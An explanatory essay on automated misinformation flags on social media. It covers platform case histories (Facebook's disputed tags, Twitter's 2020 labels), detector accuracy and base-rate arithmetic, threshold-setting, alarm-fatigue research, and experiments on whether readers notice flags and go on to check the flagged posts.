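# Automated misinformation flags as prompts to check: how they assist or displace the reader's judgement

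## Automated flags, and the difference between a verdict and a prompt to check

Social media platforms and browser tools flag some posts, which means they add a visible mark stating or implying that the post may be false or misleading. Software usually helps to pick the posts, and sometimes software adds the flag without a person's approval. Platforms and journalists also call flags labels, tags or warnings. A flagged post stays up for anyone to read, unlike a removed one.

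Suppose a post claims, without a source, that dog bites in a city have doubled in two years. One platform labels it "False". This is a verdict flag, which states a conclusion that readers can accept or reject. Another platform labels it "Check this claim: the figure has no source". This is an attention cue, which is meant to make readers examine the post and leaves the conclusion to them. They can look up the city's statistics, or decide that dog bites are not worth the trouble and leave the question open.

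The platform also needs much less information to get the attention cue right. To label the post "False" correctly, it needs to know roughly how many dog bites there were. It can write "the figure has no source" after checking only that the post cites nothing, which is true whether or not the bites doubled. So a reader who concludes from the attention cue, without checking, that the post is false may be wrong about dog bites even though the flag was accurate.

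Such shortcuts are likely because of what psychologists who study people working with machines call automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. Much of the early research concerned pilots and their cockpit instruments. The bias can be harmless as long as the software is right. Over-reliance is a narrower term for following the system's advice when the advice is wrong. A reader who disbelieves an accurate post because it is labelled "False" has over-relied on the flag. If that reader had the city's statistics open in another tab and followed the flag anyway, it would be fair to call that automation bias.

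### Where a person can step in

People who worry about automated flags often ask for a human in the loop, meaning a person who can change the outcome of an automated step before it takes effect. People use the phrase loosely, and with flags it matters a lot which person they mean.

Moderators and raters can both stop a flag before readers see it. A moderator reviews the post first, and the flag doesn't appear if the moderator disagrees with the software. Raters are users who vote on proposed notes, which are short texts giving context. A note is published only if enough raters of the right kind approve it.

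Readers see a post after it has been flagged, and their private conclusions do not change what the next reader sees. They can decide whether to believe the post and whether to pass it on. This makes them a human in the loop for judging the post, provided that they actually judge it, but not for flagging it. A platform that responds to complaints about wrong flags with "the reader decides" therefore does not address those complaints.

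### Levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. Sheridan and William Verplank had earlier drawn up a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. As the levels rise, it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then recommends one. Higher still, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, and at the highest level it acts without consulting anyone.

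"Check this claim: the figure has no source" is low on this scale because the software has only gathered a fact about the post and done a little analysis. "False" is higher because the software has finished the analysis and given the reader its conclusion, which comes close to recommending a single option (disbelieve this). With either flag, the reader still carries out whatever action follows, but if the software deleted the post, it would take over that step too.

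The same scale applies to the act of flagging, where a prompt to check can easily be more automated than a verdict, so mild wording is not evidence that a person was involved. For example, a platform could let software attach "Check this claim" to a million posts that no employee looks at, while a team of fact-checkers spends a day debating a single "False" label.

Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The scale describes only what the software gives the reader, so a designer who intends a flag to have a low level of automation may find readers responding as though the level were high.

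### Facebook's "disputed" tags

The first large trial began in December 2016. Mosseri (2016) explained in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News* that Facebook would use reports from its users, "along with other signals", to send suspicious stories to outside fact-checking organisations. Software and users therefore selected the stories to check, while professional fact-checkers decided whether they were fake. If they identified a story as fake, Facebook flagged it as disputed, linked to their article, and showed a further warning to anyone who went to share it.

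Facebook said it wanted to help people "decide for themselves what to trust and what to share", which describes a prompt to check. The label "disputed" fitted that purpose only partly, because readers learned from it that somebody disputed the story, but not that fact-checkers had found it to be fake.

Facebook dropped the tags a year later. Lyons (2017), in *Replacing Disputed Flags With Related Articles*, gave two reasons. Academic research had shown that a strong image such as a red flag "may actually entrench deeply held beliefs", and Facebook's own tests had found that people shared a false story less when it appeared with related articles than when it was flagged.

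Both reasons are weaker than they sound. The first effect, known as the backfire effect, did not appear in one follow-up study, and another work suggested that it depends heavily on context. For the second reason, Lyons's announcement contains no figures, and a fall in sharing does not show whether anyone read the related articles or thought harder about the story.

Jeff Smith, a product designer at the company, gave a third reason, which concerns the design of the tag itself and seems to me free of both problems.

 

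According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook explains why it will no longer use red 'Disputed Flags'*, Smith conceded that "it wasn't easy for people to understand exactly what was false". Readers had to click several times to reach what the fact-checkers had written, which made the flag harder to use as a prompt to check.

Fact-checkers continued to rate posts for Facebook. In the United States, they did so until 2025, when Facebook's parent company, Meta, began replacing them with notes that users write and rate.

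### Twitter's labels in 2020

Twitter began flagging doctored images and video in March 2020 and extended the practice to claims about COVID-19 in May. In *Updating our approach to misleading information*, Twitter said its labels would link to a page it had curated or to a trusted outside source, and that a warning would cover the text of some posts until the reader chose to view it. Unlike Facebook, Twitter did not wait for fact-checkers. "We're reflecting the debate, rather than stating the outcome of deliberation," said Nick Pickles, its public policy director, according to The Express Tribune.

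Within weeks, users noticed that tweets containing the words "oxygen" and "frequency" were getting a COVID-19 label, even when they were jokes. The software was apparently meant to detect a conspiracy theory that 5G masts emit a frequency that sucks oxygen out of the air. Twitter admitted the mistake to Business Insider and blamed the algorithm it used to prioritise 5G tweets for labelling.

Twitter flagged about 300,000 tweets about the US presidential election between 27 October and 11 November 2020, or 0.2% of all tweets on the subject, according to Michigan Public's *Twitter Says Steps To Curb Election Misinformation Worked* (2020). The legal scholar evelyn douek, quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Twitter says it labeled 0.2% of all election-related tweets as disputed* (2020), called that year's labelling the "first really big experiment" beyond taking posts down or leaving them up.

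The most useful record of that experiment is Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, which examined the flags as they appeared on the live platform. Zannettou collected 79 million tweets from the timelines of some 168,000 verified users and found 2,244 tweets with a flag beneath them, nearly all from November and December 2020. They carried thirteen different texts. Five of them show how blurred the line between verdict and cue was in practice:

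| Text of the flag | Share of flagged tweets | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| "This claim about election fraud is disputed" | 58.1% | News of a dispute, without the parties or the grounds |
| "Learn about US 2020 election security efforts" | 12.1% | An invitation to read, with no comment on the tweet |
| "Manipulated media" | 8.7% | A conclusion |
| "Learn how voting by mail is safe and secure" | 5.8% | An invitation to read, with the conclusion already in it |
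| "Get the facts about COVID-19" | 1.1% | An invitation to read, and a hint that the tweet lacks the facts |

One user whose tweet Twitter had flagged as disputed asked, "What exactly is Twitter disputing here?" Smith had made much the same complaint about Facebook's tags three years earlier.

Zannettou also read several hundred tweets. Among 50 pairs in which one flagged tweet quoted another, one pair seemed to have been flagged by mistake. Both tweets contained "oxygen" and either "frequency" or "frequently", and both were flagged with the COVID-19 text. Zannettou inferred that software had probably attached the flags, and Twitter's admission about the same words makes that inference fairly safe. Zannettou recommends that software send signals to human moderators, who make the final decision.

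That is sensible advice, though a single case is weak support for it, and the paper also found a problem it would not solve. In 28 of a further 122 pairs, both tweets hinted at election fraud but Twitter had flagged only one. In seven of those, the comment made its claim in a video instead of text. In another pair, Twitter flagged a tweet in English but not its French counterpart. A moderator who sees only what the software forwards will catch some wrong flags but won't see the posts that the software missed.

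Flagged tweets also drew more engagement. Among 115 users with at least three flagged tweets, the median user averaged about 10,300 likes on those and about 3,800 on the rest. These figures don't show that the flags attracted the likes, because Zannettou did not know when Twitter had added each flag, and Twitter gave priority to flagging tweets that were already spreading.

### Why one error is cheap and many are not

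Flags count as low-stakes because each one has little effect. The post stays up, and if the flag is wrong, the post's author suffers some embarrassment and a reader perhaps doubts a true claim, for example about dog bites. Twitter intended its labels for situations where "the risks of harm associated with a Tweet are less severe". Legal duties of human oversight mostly apply to decisions with more serious consequences.

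The description fits a flag alone better than it fits the penalties platforms have attached to it. Facebook barred disputed stories from advertising and could move them down the News Feed. Lyons said a demoted article typically lost 80 percent of its traffic, so a mistaken flag could do a small publisher considerable harm.

Even flags that carry no penalty matter more when there are many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty of Twitter's 300,000 election flags was wrong. That would make 15,000 wrongly flagged tweets in about two weeks. Such errors also cluster, because a faulty rule misfires on every post that fits it, as the rule about oxygen did. If one community uses the trigger words more than others, it gets most of the wrong flags.

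Wrong flags also reduce trust in correct ones. Digital Trends judged that the oxygen episode did no actual harm, since people mostly posted the two words as a joke to make the label appear, but that it hurt the feature's reputation. A reader who has learned to laugh at flags is unlikely to check the claim when the next flag is right.

### What the designer meant and what the reader sees

In late May 2020 Twitter placed a flag reading "Get the facts about mail-in ballots" under a tweet by President Trump about fraud with postal votes. On its face, the flag only drew attention to the subject. DW's *How does Twitter's tweet labeling work?* (2020) quotes Baybars Orsek, then director of the International Fact-Checking Network, describing such marks as "really advisory labels", which encouraged users to look at more information. But the flag linked to a page reporting that fact-checkers had found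 "no evidence that mail-in ballots are linked to voter fraud". The link therefore led to a verdict, which readers could guess at without clicking.

Two months later, when Facebook began adding similar labels, Poynter (2020) recalled that some people had taken the flag as an attempt to fact-check the president. Poynter insisted that a label is not a fact-check and asked whether users would know the difference.

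Readers may not treat a flag as a prompt to check, even if its designer meant it as one. Researchers cannot tell from counts of likes and shares, because a reader who checked the post and a reader who obeyed the flag may both decide not to share it. They have to observe whether people look for evidence and what they conclude when the flag is wrong.

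## How a detector's score becomes a flag

A detector is software that estimates how likely a post is to be false. It picks out a claim, looks for evidence about it and turns what it finds into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the platform displays a flag. Readers usually see only the flag, so when it is wrong they can't tell whether the software misread a joke or found the wrong evidence.

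### Choosing a claim

The post about dog bites is easy to handle at this step because it makes a single claim about a number. Many posts make no claim, and satire is often worded like a factual statement. Twitter's rule about "oxygen" and "frequency" failed on jokes for this reason.

A post can also mislead by leaving out context, even when its image is genuine. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted about 66,000 notes from Community Notes, the system in which users of X (formerly Twitter) write and rate notes on each other's posts. Each note was about an image post that the note's writer had marked as misleading. About 60% of the images were miscaptioned, meaning genuine but presented with a misleading story, and only 16% were AI-generated. A detector that inspects images for signs of AI would correctly pass the miscaptioned ones, although the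 posts containing them are misleading.

Selection also leaves out many posts. *Fact-check?* (2026) followed 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to check, and 84.4% of them had no Community Note of any kind. Some of those posts were presumably accurate and needed no note, so this is not an error rate, but it shows that volunteers never take up many doubtful-looking posts. Grok typically answered within a minute, whereas the median note that X displayed appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The case for automating the work rests largely on these gaps in coverage and speed.

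### Finding the evidence

Once the software has a claim, it can search for an earlier fact-check of it. This works well when one exists. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a database of some 24,000 summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, and searched it for text similar to each claim they tested. The right article was among the first three results 96% of the time.

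However, they searched with PolitiFact's own wording of the claims, and people on social media often reword claims. Suppose fact-checkers have rated as false a claim that dog bites in a city doubled. A new post says that *reports* of dog bites doubled, which is true because the city opened a telephone line for reporting them. The two sentences are nearly identical, so a similarity search will probably match them and give the new post the flag meant for the false claim.

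If nobody has checked the claim before, the software has to retrieve evidence from the web or a library of documents and work out whether it supports the claim. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods on four sets of claims with known answers. Some methods retrieved evidence, while others were given only the claim and predicted a label from its wording or from what they had learned in training. The table gives the best accuracy for each kind of method. The methods chose among three or four labels, including "not enough information", and random guessing scored between 24% and 35%.

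| Test set | Claims | Best with retrieved evidence | Best from the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Real-world claims, checked against web pages | 70.9% | 64.0% |
| SciFact | Expert-written claims in the life sciences | 70.2% | 47.0% |
| ClimateCheck | Social media claims about climate | 39.7% | 61.8% |
| ClimateFEVER | Real-world climate claims, checked against Wikipedia | 45.2% | 44.5% |

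The ClimateCheck row is the worrying one for social media. Its claims are informal and its evidence consists of 394,000 scientific abstracts, so the two share few words and the search often retrieves the wrong papers. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, fell from 54% to 35% on this set when it received the retrieved evidence. Usmanova and colleagues saw the same kind of drop with a stronger commercial model. When they replaced the retrieved documents with the correct ones, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points across the four sets, so much of the problem comes from the search.

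The 61.8% isn't reassuring either, because a method that doesn't use evidence can only have learned what false climate claims tend to sound like. A platform that used it would flag accurate posts written in the same style.

### How accurate the verdicts are

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 language models on about 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the claims that deserve a label and seldom gives that label to others. Standard models given no outside information scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Web search added 0.50 to the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given the PolitiFact summaries.

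That last figure deserves less weight because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do well by finding the right article and copying the label. The result is promising for matching repeated claims, but it is little evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that PolitiFact has never examined.

Breaking news is the hardest case of that sort. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,392 claims, each real, fake or ambiguous, about news events of November 2025. The models received only evidence available three days before the event, on the day or three days after. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which had the best average, was right about 80% of the time with evidence from the day and 82% with three more days of it. That gap is small, but a language model wrote the claims, which people then checked, and real rumours may be harder.

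The models showed a different weakness when given early evidence. Three days before the event, the evidence was too thin to settle 84% of the claims, so the right answer for those was "ambiguous". Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly only 24% of the time, mostly because it still called claims real or fake. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 81%, slightly less than the 84% a program would score by always answering "ambiguous".

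Similar failures have also occurred on the live platform. In October 2025, an AI-drafted note said a video of that month's protests in Boston was from 2017, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Another bot wrote as though Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021. Tests can miss such errors even if they use recent claims, since many recent claims concern old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found claims from late 2025 that models could answer from what they had learned in training.

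Human fact-checkers disagree with one another, which also limits how accurate any detector can appear. *@Grok Is This True?*, an analysis of fact-checking requests to chatbots on X, compared ratings of 100 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time, so a detector that matched one of them perfectly would still disagree with another fairly often. Grok's replies on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and those of Perplexity, a rival chatbot, 57.7%. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly agreed with the fact-checkers at a rate not significantly different from the fact-checkers' rate of agreement with one another.

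All of these models have successors, which may do better. But even a much better detector faces a problem related to the posts it is applied to.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's decision has four possible outcomes. A flag on a false post is a true positive, and a flag on an accurate post is a false positive. A false post without a flag is a false negative, and an accurate post without a flag is a true negative.

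Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts are false. The base rate, meaning the share of all posts that are false, is then 5%. The detector catches 80% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the accurate ones. Now suppose a researcher tests the same detector on a set of posts, half of them false, as is common in experiments.

| | 50 false posts in 1,000 | 500 false posts in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 40 | 400 |
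| False positives | 95 | 50 |
| False negatives | 10 | 100 |
| True negatives | 855 | 450 |
| Flags in total | 135 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 89% |

The last row is the detector's precision. It falls from 89% to 30% although the detector has not changed, because there are now 950 accurate posts for it to be wrong about. In general, if the detector catches a share h of false posts and wrongly flags a share f of accurate ones, and the base rate is b, then:

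precision = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The detector's overall accuracy is higher at the low base rate (89.5%) than in the balanced experiment (85%), even though most of its flags at the low base rate are wrong. A detector that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate at that base rate.

Real detectors do worse than the invented one. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six on about 21,700 images, half of them AI-generated. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had the highest precision, at 79%. It caught 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the others. At those rates, if 5% of the images in a feed were AI-generated, precision would be about 16%.

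The rates also change over time. RINE, a specialised detector in the same test, caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, as image generators improved.

### Setting the threshold

The platform can raise precision by requiring a higher score before it flags a post, but then it misses more false posts. The right threshold depends on how much harm wrong flags and missed posts each do.

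Let p be the probability that a post is false, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. If the platform flags the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it doesn't, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × c_FP is less than p × c_FN, which rearranges to:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

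If a false positive and a false negative are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and the platform should flag only posts that are more likely false than not. This threshold suits a verdict flag, because a wrong one may lead readers to disbelieve an accurate post. A wrong attention cue might do much less harm, because the reader only spends a moment checking. If a false positive does a fifth as much harm as a false negative, the threshold drops to 1/6, or about 0.17.

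Whether the detector in the example is worth using depends on how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives. If each false negative causes one unit of harm, the 50 false posts cause 50 units without flags. With flags, there are 10 false negatives and 95 false positives. If a false positive is as harmful as a false negative, the total is 105 units, and the platform would do better to switch the detector off. If a false positive causes only a fifth of a unit, the total is 29, and the detector is well worth using.

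This lower threshold is justified only if readers do check. Suppose half of them check and the other half believe the flag. The average false positive then does 0.6 of a unit of harm, halfway between 0.2 and 1, and the threshold rises to about 0.38. If everyone believes the flag, the threshold returns to 0.5, however gently the platform has worded the flag. If readers ignore the flag, a false post does as much harm as it would without one.

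The formula also needs a true probability, which a detector's score may not be. Suppose a developer tunes a detector on a set of posts, half of them false, so that 90% of those scoring 0.9 are false, or odds of 9 to 1. In a feed where 5% of posts are false, the odds before seeing the score are 1 to 19 instead of even. The odds for a post scoring 0.9 therefore fall to 9 to 19, which is about a 32% chance that it is false. If a platform treated the score as a probability and put a verdict flag on posts scoring 0.9, about two thirds of those posts would be accurate.

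### What repeated false alarms do

So far we have considered each flag separately, but readers see many flags and remember some of them. Engineers long ago faced the same problem with alarms in cockpits and control rooms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a dangerous event, so most of the alarms are false. Operators then trust the system less and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Alarms that are right less than half the time seem especially prone to this effect, and the flags in the example are right 30% of the time.

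False alarms and misses affect people differently. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, separate compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. (Reliance here does not mean over-reliance.) False alarms should therefore weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. Some had a perfect warning system, some had none, and others had one that was only 60% reliable, with either a low threshold that produced false alerts or a high one that produced misses. The results fitted Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance.

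The split is imperfect, though. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, whereas misses lowered only reliance.

For attention cues, this asymmetry is a reason to avoid a very low threshold. Readers lose nothing when they stop treating unflagged posts as safe, since nobody has checked most of them, but they lose the whole benefit of the cue if they stop looking into flagged posts.

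How fast this happens to readers is uncertain. The findings conflict even for drivers, to whom a collision warning matters far more than a flag on a post does to a reader. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites some simulator studies in which false alarms reduced compliance and others in which compliance hardly varied with the rate of false alarms. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings, whether fairly reliable or not.

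A control-room operator who responds to a false alarm finds nothing wrong and learns from it, but someone reading a feed discovers that a flag was wrong only by checking the post. At 30% precision, a reader who checks each flagged post finds an accurate one seven times out of ten and has good reason to stop checking, while a reader who believes every flag never discovers the errors. Over time, a low threshold could discourage the readers it was meant for from checking.

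### Graded flags

One approach from alarm research is the "likelihood alarm", which indicates how likely it is that something is wrong. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed it in 1988. In their experiment, participants did a tracking task while watching a display of numbers for a signal, and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could improve how participants divided their attention between the tasks, without necessarily adding to the demands on it.

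In the example, the platform might divide its 135 flags into two grades. Suppose 25 of the flagged posts have high scores, and 20 of those are false. All 25 get a strong flag, which has a precision of 80%. The other 110 get a weak flag, and 20 of them are false, or 18%, just above the threshold of 0.17. Readers with little time now know which flags to look into first, although the detector itself is no better.

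More than four in five weak flags are still wrong, and readers may learn to ignore them. That would leave only the 20 false posts under strong flags, half of what the detector caught. Adding more grades may not help. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey compared three-stage and four-stage alarms with ordinary ones, and noted that people might reduce four stages to two by treating the lower two the same and the upper two the same.

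Grades preserve information that a single label loses. With one threshold at 0.5, a post that scores 0.51 gets the same "False" label as one that scores 0.99. In *More Than Just Warnings*, Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025) criticise existing labels for often classing posts with conflicting evidence as false. In their experiment with 537 people, finer-grained indicators led to more nuanced opinions. A platform gets this benefit only if its scores mean what they appear to mean, so it would have to keep checking them against posts from its own feed.

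## Whether readers notice a flag and check the post

A flag works as a prompt to check only if readers see it, understand it and look into the claim, and if checking improves their judgement. Researchers have decent evidence that people see flags, at least in experiments, but much less that people then check anything. The largest experiments on checking found that it can make people more likely to believe a false story.

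Some readers drop out at each step, and the losses compound. Suppose 1,000 people scroll past the flagged post about dog bites. If 600 see the flag, half of those understand it, and a tenth of those who understand it check the figure, only 30 people do so. Even if all 1,000 saw the flag, only 50 would check the figure at the same rates.

### Seeing the flag

People look at a post for an average of 1.7 seconds on a phone and 2.5 seconds on a desktop computer, according to Facebook figures cited in *Discovering why people believe disinformation about healthcare*. In that time, the flag competes for the reader's attention with a headline, a picture and the name of whoever shared the post.

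In *Visual Attention to Fake News Flags in Social Media News Posts*, Kießling, Wiedmann and Figl (2022) used an eye tracker to record where 34 people, mostly students, looked when shown 12 invented posts in the style of Facebook. Each post had three flags, which rated the user who shared it, the source and the article. Each flag was a coloured scale with an arrow at the red end for a warning or at the green end for a verification.

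According to the study's statistical model, participants looked at the article's flag for about 0.65 seconds, the source's for 0.44 and the user's for 0.40. Red flags did not get significantly more attention than green ones. Participants looked about 0.06 seconds longer at a flag that differed from the other two on the same post.

People look at flags, and they look longest at the one on the article. But the experiment kept each post on the screen for 30 seconds, nearly 18 times the average of 1.7 seconds on a phone. If readers divided 1.7 seconds in the same proportions, the article's flag would get less than 0.04 seconds, too short for the eye tracker to count as a look. Readers in a hurry presumably divide their time differently, but we can't tell how from this experiment.

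Kießling and colleagues found that the more strongly participants favoured an article and thought it important, the longer they looked at warnings compared with verifications. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people do not avoid looking at flags that contradict them. However, participants rated each article after seeing its flags, so the flags may have affected the ratings. It is also unclear whether a reader who looks longer is doubting the post or the flag.

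### Bigger flags

Sharevski, Pieroni and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Context, a Red Flag, or Both*, tried to make Twitter's flags harder to overlook. Twitter's small tags, in its own shade of blue, blended into the page. The researchers wrote two longer tags for misleading tweets about COVID-19. One used the acronym SPAM, for "Strange, Potentially Adverse Misinformation", and compared the tweet to junk email. The other used FFS, for "For Facts' Sake", and said that facts in the tweet were missing, manipulated, out of context or unsourced.

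Of the 337 participants, 176 compared the new wording with Twitter's tags. The other 161 compared Twitter's tags with versions that also had a large, half-transparent red flag across the tweet.

| New design | Preferred the new design | Preferred Twitter's tag |
|---|---|---|
| SPAM, text only | 46.3% | 41.1% |
| SPAM with red flag | 46.0% | 37.9% |
| FFS, text only | 50.8% | 33.5% |
| FFS with red flag | 46.0% | 38.4% |

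The paper reports that a majority preferred the new designs, but only one of the four versions passed 50%. The red flag did not make either design more popular, but it did change people's reasons for preferring them. Among those who preferred the SPAM design, 10% of the text-only group said it grabbed their attention, compared with 42% of the group shown the red flag. For FFS, the figures were 7% and 48%.

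These answers are weaker evidence than eye tracking because the survey had already directed participants' attention to both designs. Most participants said the new tags had helped them dismiss the tweets (62% for SPAM and 68% for FFS). But both tweets were misleading, so the experiment cannot show whether people would dismiss accurate tweets just as readily if they carried the tags.

### What readers take the flag to mean

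Readers can notice a flag and still not know what to do with it. One participant in that study preferred FFS to a tag saying "disputed" because "Everything is disputed by someone." Twitter took a similar view in 2021, when it stopped using "disputed", citing a need for more context, and switched to labels such as "misleading".

The new label is easier to understand, but it is also closer to a verdict. The same seems to be true of the red flags. One participant liked them because they would "tell me easily what to avoid". That reader treats the flag as the answer and sees no need to check the post.

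The FFS wording has the opposite problem. It lists four possible faults but doesn't specify which one applies, so a reader who wants to check the tweet doesn't know where to start. "The figure has no source" is more useful because it identifies one fault, which the reader can confirm by looking at the post.

### Noticing without changing one's mind

Yongnam Jung (2026) tested flags on short videos with 322 American TikTok users. Participants used a copy of the app's interface that ended with a video containing misinformation. Six groups saw the video with a flag and a seventh saw it without one. Some of the six groups first saw a general warning about misinformation. Some also saw a message cautioning them about flagged content. This message either disappeared after five seconds or stayed until they clicked "OK".

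Participants noticed the flags and messages, but they found the video about as credible whether or not they saw a flag. Neither the flag nor the message significantly reduced belief in the misinformation or the intention to share it, and the version that required a click did no better. People who depended more on TikTok believed the video more, and people with higher media literacy believed it less.

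The experiment could easily have missed small effects, since the group without a flag was apparently only about 46 people and everyone went through the sequence only once. Jung suggests that people may need to see warnings repeatedly, and that fast, absorbing videos may distract them from the warnings. But an experiment with Twitter's labels on misinformation about immigration also found no direct effect on credibility or on the intention to share.

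Perhaps the flag made people think harder, but they reached the same conclusion anyway. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, can help detect that effort. Moravec, Minas and Dennis used it in 2019 to measure the mental activity that flags evoke. As Kießling and colleagues point out, EEG cannot show where a person is looking. Extra activity also doesn't show whether readers are weighing the evidence or looking for reasons to believe the fact-checkers are biased, since both take effort.

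### Covering the post

A platform can also interrupt readers to slow them down before they read, judge or share a post, as Twitter did with its click-through warnings in 2020. Designers call this kind of deliberate interruption "friction".

Sharevski and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and concluded that people heed covers of this kind but not the tags beneath a post. That may show which design readers notice, but "heed" could mean that they learn from the cover that the claim is doubtful, click through and read the post more carefully, or that they find the click too much trouble and scroll on.

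A reader who scrolls past a covered post hasn't judged it, so the flag has failed as a prompt to check. A platform might still count this as a success, because fewer people see false posts. But accurate posts that are covered by mistake lose readers too. At the 30% precision of the earlier example, seven in ten covered posts would be accurate.

Researchers could test whether a cover informs readers or only deters them by putting covers on accurate posts as well as false ones. If readers avoid both equally, the cover only deters them. If they open both and then believe the accurate posts more than the false ones, the cover may be helping them judge.

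Sharevski and colleagues describe covers as better suited to content that people should avoid seeing, and tags as suited to disputed content where the decision is left to the user. But on their reading of the evidence, readers tend to ignore tags, the design that leaves them most free to judge.

### Accuracy prompts

An accuracy prompt directs people's attention to accuracy without classifying any post. For example, a platform might remind users to consider whether news is true before they share it. Accuracy prompts are based on a popular theory that people often share false news because they aren't thinking about accuracy, rather than because they believe it or don't care whether it's true.

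In an online experiment, researchers showed 1,524 American social media users a simulated feed of true news, false news and posts that weren't news. Accuracy prompts increased the sharing of true news relative to false news but had no effect on which posts people liked. People may also become less likely to share a post without disbelieving it. *From TikTok to Telegram* (Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues, 2026) compares such a prompt with other interventions across several platforms.

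In *Looks Real, or Really Fake*, Wojdynski, Binford and Jefferson (2019) asked 49 people to read four science articles from unfamiliar sources and classify each as true or false news. Reminding participants beforehand that fake news exists helped them identify the false articles, and they didn't misclassify significantly more of the true ones. This suggests that the reminder improved discernment (the ability to tell true posts from false ones) rather than making people believe everything less. But with only 49 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in wrongly rejected true articles.

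Accuracy prompts, which are general reminders to think about accuracy, are a useful benchmark for flags that prompt readers to check a post. A platform can show them without using a detector to pick out doubtful posts, so they never wrongly cast suspicion on a particular post. If a flag such as "Check this claim" only makes readers think briefly about accuracy, a general reminder could have much the same effect. The detector's errors are justified only if directing readers to the right posts helps them more than a general reminder would.

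### Going to look

There is less direct evidence on whether flags lead people to check than on any other part of the chain, and it looks discouraging. Sharevski and colleagues report from earlier research that users rarely follow the advice in tags such as "Get the facts". One of their own participants described reading Twitter on the phone while walking the dog, thinking "I should look something up" and then getting busy with other things. This participant noticed the problem and meant to check but didn't have time, and changing the flag's colour would not have helped with that.

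Some designs make posts easier to check. In *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh and Karger (2024) note that people often don't click on links in social media, even links they share. Their extension therefore shows assessments beside the link. These come from people the reader has chosen to trust, and the extension fades links that those people consider inaccurate.

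Thirty-two people used the extension for two weeks. The researchers asked them to assess two pieces of content a day, so we can't tell from the study how often they would have checked anything without being asked. The extension gives readers a verdict from a friend instead of a platform. They may welcome that more, but they no longer have to examine the claim themselves.

People sometimes check posts on their own when it is easy enough. In the study described earlier, X users asked Grok about tens of thousands of posts. This shows that some readers want to check posts, but not what share of readers do, or whether a flag would lead more of them to check.

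### When a search makes things worse

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested what happens when people do check. They ran five experiments in the United States between late 2019 and late 2021, using popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sources. Usually five or six professional fact-checkers rated each article, and their most common rating counted as the right answer.

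In the first and last experiments, one group searched online before judging the articles and another judged them without being prompted to search. In the other three, the same people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching changed the share of judgements that rated an article as true.

| Experiment | Articles | Change for false articles | Change for true articles |
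|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Published within two days | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Published within two days | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Same articles, at least three months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | About COVID-19, within three days | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Within three days, search compulsory | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching increased belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer in the other direction. The effect remained when people searched months later, even though fact-checkers had had time to respond.

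The last column shows a more mixed result. Searching tended to increase belief in articles generally. In the first and fifth experiments, it increased belief in true articles more than in false ones, but in the other three it increased belief in false articles more. Searching therefore did not always worsen discernment, but it clearly failed to protect people from false stories.

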